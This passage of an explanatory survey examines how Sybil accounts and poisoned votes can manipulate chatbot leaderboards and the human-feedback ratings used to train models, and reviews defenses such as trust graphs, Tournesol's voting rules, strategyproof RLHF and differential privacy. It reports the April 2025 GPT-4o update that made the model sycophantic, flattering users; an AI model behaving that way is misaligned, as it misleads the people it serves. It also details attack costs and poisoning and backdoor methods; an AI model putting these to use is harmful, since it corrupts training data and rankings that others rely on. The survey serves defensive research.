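Hiding the names should stop people from voting for a favorite. But Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could usually recognize a model from its answer with about 95% accuracy, simply by training software on the words it used. They then simulated an attacker who votes for one model whenever it appears, using real votes from the site as a starting point:

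| Starting place | Votes needed to rise one place | Votes needed to reach first |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 696 | 696 |
| 3rd | 903 | 1,668 |
| 4th | 1,236 | 1,880 |
| 5th | 322 | 3,127 |

At the bottom of the ranking, where models have fewer votes, 381 votes raised the last of 129 models by four places.

Because the attacker also has to wait for the right model to appear, collecting those 3,127 votes took 206,000 comparisons. Without any defenses, one account could make all of them, and the attack would cost about $440, mostly to train the software that recognizes the model. If the site allowed 100 comparisons per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, and codes to verify them would add about $536. Sybils are close to essential for this attack, unlike the one with 200 thumbs up.

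Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a model's rank by rigging votes in comparisons where it doesn't appear. If a rival is just ahead of the model, a vote for any third model against that rival lowers the rival's score and helps the attacker's model overtake it. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included the model. In one test, a model rose five or six places without appearing in any rigged comparison. Hundreds of votes were enough for smaller gains.

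These figures are for an attacker who recognizes every model. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess which was which, the average gain was three to five places.

Fleisig and colleagues show that this kind of ranking was still open to manipulation in 2026. In their study of about 100,000 public votes on 55 models, fewer than 2,000 strategic votes moved many models up two or three places, and 10,000 moved some up by as many as 20 places.

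They also describe an attack in which every vote can be honest. If a model is unusually good at one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote for whichever answer is better. They don't need to know which model is which, and no check on the votes would detect the attack. A company can also raise its model's rank without any votes from its supporters, by submitting copies of another model that usually loses to its own but beats rival models. Combining the attacks raised one or more models by up to 45 places. The live site has about 300 models and its own defenses, so the gains there could be quite different.

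### What the leaderboard did about it

Huang and colleagues warned Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on countermeasures. The site already limited how often people could vote, blocked bots, looked for suspicious users and discarded votes on answers that revealed a model's name. By January 2025, it was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software.

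A site could also compare each account's votes with those of typical users to detect attackers. An attacker can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model isn't involved. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that the site can identify anyone who copies it. Larger changes catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for honest visitors.

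Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes for a model that was very likely to lose. It reduced the attacker's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. A strict filter could also slow the rise of a model that is better than its past results suggest.

Huang and colleagues also proposed ignoring votes on prompts that somebody has used before. An attacker would then have to prepare new prompts at about $2.20 each, or nearly $7,000 for 3,127 votes and about $450,000 if each of the 206,000 comparisons needed its own prompt. These measures make an attack more expensive but don't limit what it can achieve. Huang and colleagues accept that they can't stop somebody who can hire many real people to vote.

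### Real attacks, and harm without an attacker

None of these studies documents a real campaign of poisoned ratings against a deployed AI model. They used simulations or models that the researchers trained themselves. Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard, but that statement is now old and covers only one site. For chatbots, the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because developers keep the ratings private and a poisoned thumbs up looks like any other.

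Poor ratings can also do harm when nobody is attacking the system. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that poor votes can make an open leaderboard unreliable even when they are only 10% of the total, and that these votes can come from visitors who don't care which answer is better.

A more serious case happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its published explanation, OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs up and thumbs down as an extra training signal. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

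OpenAI's standard evaluations hadn't revealed the problem, and a small user trial had gone well. The trial had the same weakness as the training signal, since people who enjoy flattery will also say they like the new model. Checking for fake accounts wouldn't have helped, because the thumbs-up ratings could all have come from different people who meant them.

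## Do these guarantees carry over to ratings that train AI models?

Limiting the influence of fake accounts might stop one person from using many accounts to teach a model something false or unsafe. But the guarantees of SumUp and MeritRank hold only under certain conditions, and ratings of chatbot answers meet few of them.

### Chatbot users don't vouch for one another

SumUp needs a trust graph, but chatbot users have no links to one another, because they talk only to the model.

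Training data doesn't include any links either. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the entries in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Each entry has a prompt, two answers and a record of which one the rater preferred. A developer who wanted to apply a trust graph to such data would also need to know who gave each rating.

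A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of a trust graph on human preference data. Two recent papers come close. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, that AI agents made to service providers over 157 days. A provider's rating depends on the paths of payments that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending. This made the ratings about 23 times as hard to manipulate as those from collaborative filtering, which relies on similarities between customers.

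Payments are a promising source of links because fake ones cost money, but a chatbot subscription connects a customer only to the AI company. A graph of these payments would have no links between customers, so it couldn't be used to tell which customers to trust.

*EigenBench* (2025) calculates trust among language models that judge one another's answers. A model's score is the share of time it would serve as judge if each judge passed the role to the model whose answers it rated best. The method scores models instead of human raters. It starts with equal trust in every model and has no seed, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem suggests that someone could manipulate it by entering copies. This risk is smaller if the researchers decide which models take part.

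### The other four assumptions

A developer can easily find a trusted seed among its staff or the raters it has met and paid. But everyone gets the same model, so the developer can't protect small communities by letting each user be their own seed.

SumUp also assumes that many people vote on the same object. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so most answers get one rating or none. If the only rating comes from a Sybil, no honest votes will oppose it, and SumUp will count it because one vote is within the limit.

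The developer could treat the whole training set as one object, but nearly every user would then be voting on it, which raises SumUp's theoretical limit from about one vote per attack edge to O(log n). Leaderboards fit SumUp better because thousands of visitors vote on the same models.

The guarantees also assume that a vote on one object doesn't affect others. This was true on Digg, where a vote for one story left every other story's total unchanged, but in training, a rating of one answer can change how the model answers other prompts. The attack by Hillel and colleagues depends on this. Their attacker adds an ordinary question to a prompt that tells the model to flip a coin between a true and a false answer. After training on the ratings, the model can give the false answer even when the prompt contains only the question.

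Finally, SumUp's penalties depend on recognizing bogus votes. Tran and colleagues say that a collector acting for all users should mark votes as bogus only on objective grounds, which few objects offer. A developer has such grounds for some ratings of AI answers, such as those that depend on whether code has a security flaw or whether an animal exists, but can't check whether a user was right to prefer the friendlier of two answers.

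Training gives a developer more time to check ratings. A vote on a news story can have an effect within hours, but a developer can hold ratings until the next training run and delete any it recognizes as poisoned.

### Twenty attack edges and ten prompts

This example is only an illustration, since nobody has tested SumUp this way. Suppose a developer has a trust graph, shows the same answers to many users, and runs SumUp separately for each prompt. An attacker who wants to promote an invented animal has 20 attack edges, with Sybils behind each, and gets ten prompts about the animal into the system.

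SumUp counts about 20 of the attacker's votes on each prompt, so 10 prompts give the attacker about 200 counted votes, the number of poisoned ratings in Hillel and colleagues' main tests. The attacker could get about 2,000 votes counted by using 100 prompts, even though SumUp keeps to its limit on each one.

The attacker would probably affect the model less than in the study, because honest users here rate the same answers as the attacker. In the study, the honest ratings were about other subjects. If 180 honest people rate each prompt, the attacker has 10% of the votes, as in the study, but would be outvoted on every prompt.

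The developer could also treat all ten prompts as one object, which would reduce the attacker's 200 votes to about 20. But it would have to recognize that the prompts belong together. An attacker can make that difficult by asking about the animal's diet in one prompt and about planning a trip to see it in another. Grouping prompts also reduces honest users' influence, because someone who carefully rated ten answers would have only one vote.

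SumUp's penalties would help a little. SumUp removes an attack edge with a capacity of one after six marked votes. If the developer marked every bogus vote after each prompt, SumUp would remove all 20 edges after the sixth prompt, but by then it would have counted 120 bogus votes. A developer who can recognize these votes would do better to delete them all before training.

### MeritRank scores as weights

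MeritRank limits an attacker's total score, so it avoids this problem if a developer uses the scores correctly. Suppose the raters have 100 points in total and an attacker has honestly earned one of them. The developer uses an α of 0.4, the value in many of Nasrulin and colleagues' tests.

At that setting, an attacker's Sybils can add up to 1.5 times the honest score. At that limit, the attacker's accounts have 2.5 points out of a new total of 101.5, or 2.46%. With an α of 0.1, a more typical value for random walks, they would have 10 points out of 109, or about 9%.

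An increase from 1% to 2.5% could matter, because Sanderson and colleagues found that 2% was enough to create a backdoor in a model trained with DPO, though not in one trained with a separate reward model.

The example also assumes that the developer divides each account's weight among its ratings. If the developer instead multiplied every rating by the account's score, an attacker could double their influence by submitting twice as many ratings.

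Even with the weight divided up, a limit on the attacker's share of all ratings doesn't limit their share on one topic. Suppose the other raters have 99 points and spend 1% of them, or 0.99 points, on questions about a certain medicine. An attacker who spends all 2.5 points there has 72% of the weight on that topic, compared with about 50% without Sybils. A developer would therefore need a limit for each topic as well as one for the whole dataset, and would again have to decide which prompts belong together.

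### A good reputation score can still make a bad vote

Tran and colleagues warn that a Sybil-resistant reputation system doesn't automatically produce a Sybil-resistant voting system, because the parallel attack gets around any limit that applies only to each account's score. They describe two ways to use reputation in a vote. A site can weight each vote by the voter's score or count only votes from accounts that score above a threshold.

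Weighting votes by MeritRank scores is reasonably safe because MeritRank limits the total score an attacker's Sybils can get, but accepting every account that reaches a threshold is not. Suppose an attacker's main account has 100 points, α is 0.4, and there is no connectivity decay. Sybils side by side can share 60 points. If the developer accepts ratings from every account with at least one point, the attacker can create 60 Sybils with one point each and have 61 accepted accounts, while an honest rater with 100 points has one.

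Raising the threshold to ten points would leave the attacker with seven accounts, but it would also exclude honest people with fewer than ten points. To keep the protection, a developer therefore has to weight each account's ratings by its score, even though a list of accepted accounts would be easier to manage.

### How Tournesol turns vouches into voting rights

The closest working system is Tournesol, where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which is better and by how much. These comparisons are much like the preference data used in RLHF. But many people can judge each video, because the videos stay the same, unlike a chatbot's answers.

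Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, describe how the site turns these comparisons into scores. It begins by giving each user a trust score between 0 and 1. Users with an email address from an organization that controls who gets one, such as the World Health Organization, start with 1. Everybody else starts with 0 and needs other users to vouch for them. The trust of user v is

min(1, starting trust + 0.8 × the sum of T/(5 + n))

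where the sum covers everyone who vouched for v, T is a voucher's own trust, and n is the number of people that voucher has vouched for.

The 5 encourages people to vouch. Without it, the formula would divide a user's trust only among the people they had vouched for, so each new vouch would greatly reduce the value of the earlier ones. With the 5, a fully trusted user gives 0.13 to a single person they vouch for, or 0.08 each to five people. A fully trusted user who vouches for 1,000 Sybils gives them just under 0.8 in total.

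Sybils can pass trust on to more Sybils, but at least 20% of it disappears at each step. Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can change everybody's trust, in total, by at most 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or four times that user's own trust. MeritRank's random-walk formula gives the same multiple when α is 0.2. A fully trusted attacker could get close to this limit, since 1,000 Sybils that all vouched for one another would have a total trust of about 3.9.

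An outsider can do much less. If a fully trusted user vouches only for one of the attacker's accounts, that account gets a trust score of 0.13. Even with unlimited Sybils, the attacker's total trust can't exceed about 0.67, which is less than one honest user's full vote.

### A shared budget for untrusted accounts

If voting rights depended only on trust, people nobody had vouched for would have no influence. Tournesol's users asked for a gentler rule, so the site gives untrusted raters a budget of voting rights on each video, equal to 2 plus 10% of the total trust of the people who rated it. Ratings that users keep private have half the usual weight.

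The site finds the minimum voting right that uses up this budget, and raises everybody below the minimum to that level. If only a few untrusted people rate a video, each can get a full vote. If 1,000 do, they share the budget. It has these values when all the trusted raters have a trust of 1 and a large number of Sybils rate the same video:

| Fully trusted raters | Budget for untrusted accounts | Their share of all voting rights |
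|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 50 | 7 | 12% |
| 200 | 22 | 10% |

This limit is stronger than a separate limit for each attacker, because all untrusted accounts share one budget no matter how many attackers there are. But honest newcomers share it too, so with 50 trusted raters and 1,000 Sybils, an honest newcomer's voting right would fall to 0.007. The budget also applies to each video separately, so an attacker can use it again on the next one.

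### How Tournesol combines opinions

Tournesol first uses each user's comparisons to estimate how that user would score every video they have compared, with a generalized version of the Bradley–Terry model that Chatbot Arena uses. An account that makes 1,000 comparisons still has only one score for each video. Extra comparisons make that estimate more certain, which can increase its effect, but they don't count as extra votes. In ordinary preference training, 1,000 comparisons from one account are 1,000 training examples.

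Users don't all use the same scale, so the site adjusts their scores to match those of up to 100 very active users. These users need a trust of only 0.1. Under the trust formula, a fully trusted attacker could bring 13 Sybils above that level by having them vouch for one another. The Sybils would also have to be among the most active users, and the site uses median-like methods that limit the influence a few of them could have.

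The site then chooses the overall score m that minimizes

m²/(2L) + the sum of w × the distance between m and x

where x is a user's score for the video, w is that user's voting right, and L is 0.1. The first term pulls the result towards zero, so a video needs support from several people to get a high score. Hoang and colleagues prove that adding a voting right of w can change m by at most L × w. A fully trusted user can therefore change it by 0.1, or at most ten points after the site converts it to its public scale from −100 to 100. The proof covers only this step and not the effect a user may have on other people's scales.

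Distances above and below a user's score don't count equally. Tournesol wants videos that nearly everyone considers good, so it aims for a score that about 80% of the voting rights would support. (The printed formula appears to have two coefficients swapped, because it would choose a score that only about 20% would support.)

This makes it hard to promote a bad video with Sybils. Under the intended rule, one fully trusted rater who strongly dislikes a video is enough to stop untrusted accounts from giving it a positive score. Burying a good video is easier, because the attacker needs only about 20% of the voting rights. With 13 or fewer fully trusted raters, untrusted accounts can hold more than 20%, so Sybils could push a video's score below zero even if every trusted rater liked it.

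Many videos on Tournesol probably have that few raters. By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Videos had appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, so they had at most about 11 raters on average.

### What the tests of Tournesol's method covered

Hoang and colleagues tested their method on artificial users, repeating each test 100 times. Honest users had similar tastes, and dishonest users had exactly the opposite taste. A small L protected the results better when many users were dishonest, while a larger L made the results more accurate when most were honest. They report that with a small L the scores still tended to agree with the true ones "even given a majority of trustworthy users", presumably meaning untrustworthy ones.

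In the test as described, honest users vouch for one another and dishonest users do the same. There don't seem to be any attack edges, so the test shows what happens when attackers have only the budget for untrusted accounts, but not what happens when they trick honest people into vouching for them.

The method has run on the live site since September 2023. Some active users told Hoang and colleagues that it had improved the scores, but the paper reports no systematic survey and no measurements of real attacks.

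A chatbot developer would have to adapt the method, because Tournesol scores videos that people have compared, while a reward model has to score answers that nobody has seen yet. Hoang and colleagues leave generalizing each user's preferences to new items for future research.

### Can training itself limit a rater's influence?

Some researchers change the training method instead of deciding whom to trust. These methods don't need links between users, but most of them limit the influence of each account or rating, so a person can still gain influence by creating more of them.

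Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. In one example, two raters, here called Mia and Tom, choose between two answers. Mia cares only about accuracy and Tom only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if Mia pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Mia's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

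*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same incentive in ordinary RLHF. The way RLHF combines preferences can resemble a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option points for each alternative it beats. Voters in a Borda count can help their favorite by ranking its strongest rival lower than they think it deserves.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, the worst-case result of any strictly strategyproof method is at most 1/k as good for the group as the best possible result. This follows from a voting theorem that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

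They therefore propose a method that allows a small gain. It estimates what each rater values, takes the median for every feature, and chooses the model behavior that does best under the least favorable plausible median. Leaving out some smaller terms, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to

κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviors better. Halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons from each rater.

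This suits a small group of paid raters better than a large number of occasional users. The limit on how far the result can fall short of the best one includes a term proportional to k × √(d/n). With ten times as many raters, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. The proofs also assume that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and the main paper contains no experiments.

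The guarantee applies to each account while everybody else's ratings stay the same. It doesn't cover someone who controls several accounts. If the restaurant owner's 1,000 accounts rated alongside 400 honest people, the median would be one of the owner's ratings.

### What happens when Sybils are the majority

An experiment with hospitals training a shared model on health records shows this failure. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) scored how well the model separated two groups of patients, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. With no defense, the score was 0.83 when Sybils were 17% of participants and 0.57 when they were 33%. A defense based on the median size of participants' updates worked while Sybils were a minority. When 15 Sybils made up the majority, the median came from one of them and the score fell to 0.44.

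A defense called FoolsGold looks for participants whose updates are suspiciously similar. It worked against any number of identical Sybils. But when each Sybil added its own random noise, the Sybils looked less alike than the honest hospitals, whose patients had similar conditions. Five Sybils then increased their share of the total weight from a third to all of it in 16 rounds of training. Honest raters who agree about a good answer could also look suspicious because their ratings are similar.

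A median works much better with a limit on the attacker's total weight. In the MeritRank illustration, the attacker has 2.5 points and everyone else has 99. If the attacker's accounts all give extreme ratings, a weighted median moves from the 50th percentile of the honest ratings to about the 51st. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proofs don't cover this combination, but it would prevent the attacker from controlling the median by outnumbering honest raters.

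### Certificates that assume a share of bad data

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit, called a certificate, on an attacker's average long-run success in harming a model that keeps learning from new feedback. At each step, the next example is poisoned with a fixed probability ε. The attacker sees everything the model has learned so far before choosing each poisoned example.

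They used such certificates to choose training settings, including how quickly the model learns from each example. In one test, they trained a simple reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. Poor settings left the model open to attack, and better ones lowered the certified limit.

The certificate depends on ε, which describes the data, not any account or attacker. Bose and colleagues justify a small ε by imagining a large population of users, few of them malicious, but one person with enough accounts can make that assumption false. Bose and colleagues' image tests used values of ε from 1% to 5%, below the 10% in Hillel and colleagues' main tests.

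A trust graph could justify a value for ε. If the developer in the MeritRank illustration sampled training examples in proportion to their raters' weights, about 2.5% of them would come from the attacker. But the certificates exist only for simple models so far. Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks, which include all chatbots, to future work.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the K comparisons that most affect training, or gradually reducing their weight. This limit also doesn't apply to people, because K counts comparisons. If K is 100 and an attacker submits 200 poisoned comparisons, at least half of them stay in the data.

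### Differential privacy weakens with every account

Differential privacy hides whether any one person's data was used in training, usually by adding random noise. It also limits how much that person's data can change the model, because a large effect would reveal that the data was used. Bose and colleagues mention that this can protect against poisoning in some limited settings.

If training is differentially private, then for any possible outcome

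P(with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(without the data) + δ

where P is the probability of the outcome and δ is a very small number. Here ε measures how much the data can matter, and isn't the share of poisoned examples from the previous method.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data. The method in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* limits the influence of a single pair of answers, so the limit for someone who rates 200 pairs is 200 times as high. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead limits the combined influence of everything one user contributes, however many ratings they submit.

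But the method can recognize a user only as an account. With m accounts, e^ε becomes e^(mε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and, without an attack, there is a 1% chance that training produces a model that believes in the invented animal. Ignoring δ, an attacker could raise this chance to at most these levels:

| Accounts | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 7.4% |
| 40 | 55% |
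| 47 | No limit |

Verification codes for 47 accounts would cost about $12 at the US price. With an ε of 1, which requires less noise, five accounts would be enough to remove the limit. These figures are only what the guarantee allows, and a real attack might achieve much less.

The user-level method also treats the prompts and answers as public and protects only the users' choices between answers. Its guarantee therefore applies only to comparisons between datasets with the same prompts, and doesn't cover an attacker who writes new prompts, as Hillel and colleagues' attacker does.

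A trust graph would also help here by limiting how many of an attacker's accounts take part. If only 20 took part, the chance in this example would be at most 7.4%.

### The few raters who are right

All these limits can remove the influence of honest people who disagree with the majority for good reasons. Suppose 100 people rate a piece of code that works but skips a security check. Ninety-seven give it a thumbs up because it runs, and three security specialists give it a thumbs down. The specialists' ratings have no effect on the median. They would have no effect under Tournesol's rule either, since the specialists have only 3% of the voting rights. Removing the comparisons with the greatest effect could delete the ratings that would have taught the model something new.

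Protection from Sybils also helps the specialists, because their share of the ratings would fall from 3% to 0.3% if an attacker added 1,000 accounts. But it doesn't help them against the other 97 people in an honest vote.

A developer could give the specialists more weight by choosing some of them as seeds for questions about security. This works only if the developer knows in advance which expertise an answer needs.

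*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests modeling different groups' preferences separately instead of averaging them. The specialists' view would then remain visible as a small group's view. But Sybils can form a small group too, and the ratings alone don't show which group is real.

The same survey suggests collecting more information than a choice between two answers. If the specialists could explain why they rejected the code, the developer could run it and confirm the flaw. A single report would be enough, even from a new account, because the developer could check it directly. An attacker could still flood the developer with false reports, so the developer might need to limit how many it reviews from each part of the trust graph.

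This reply works for security flaws, arithmetic and many factual claims, but not when a minority wants a different tone or disagrees about a moral question, because then the developer has nothing to check.
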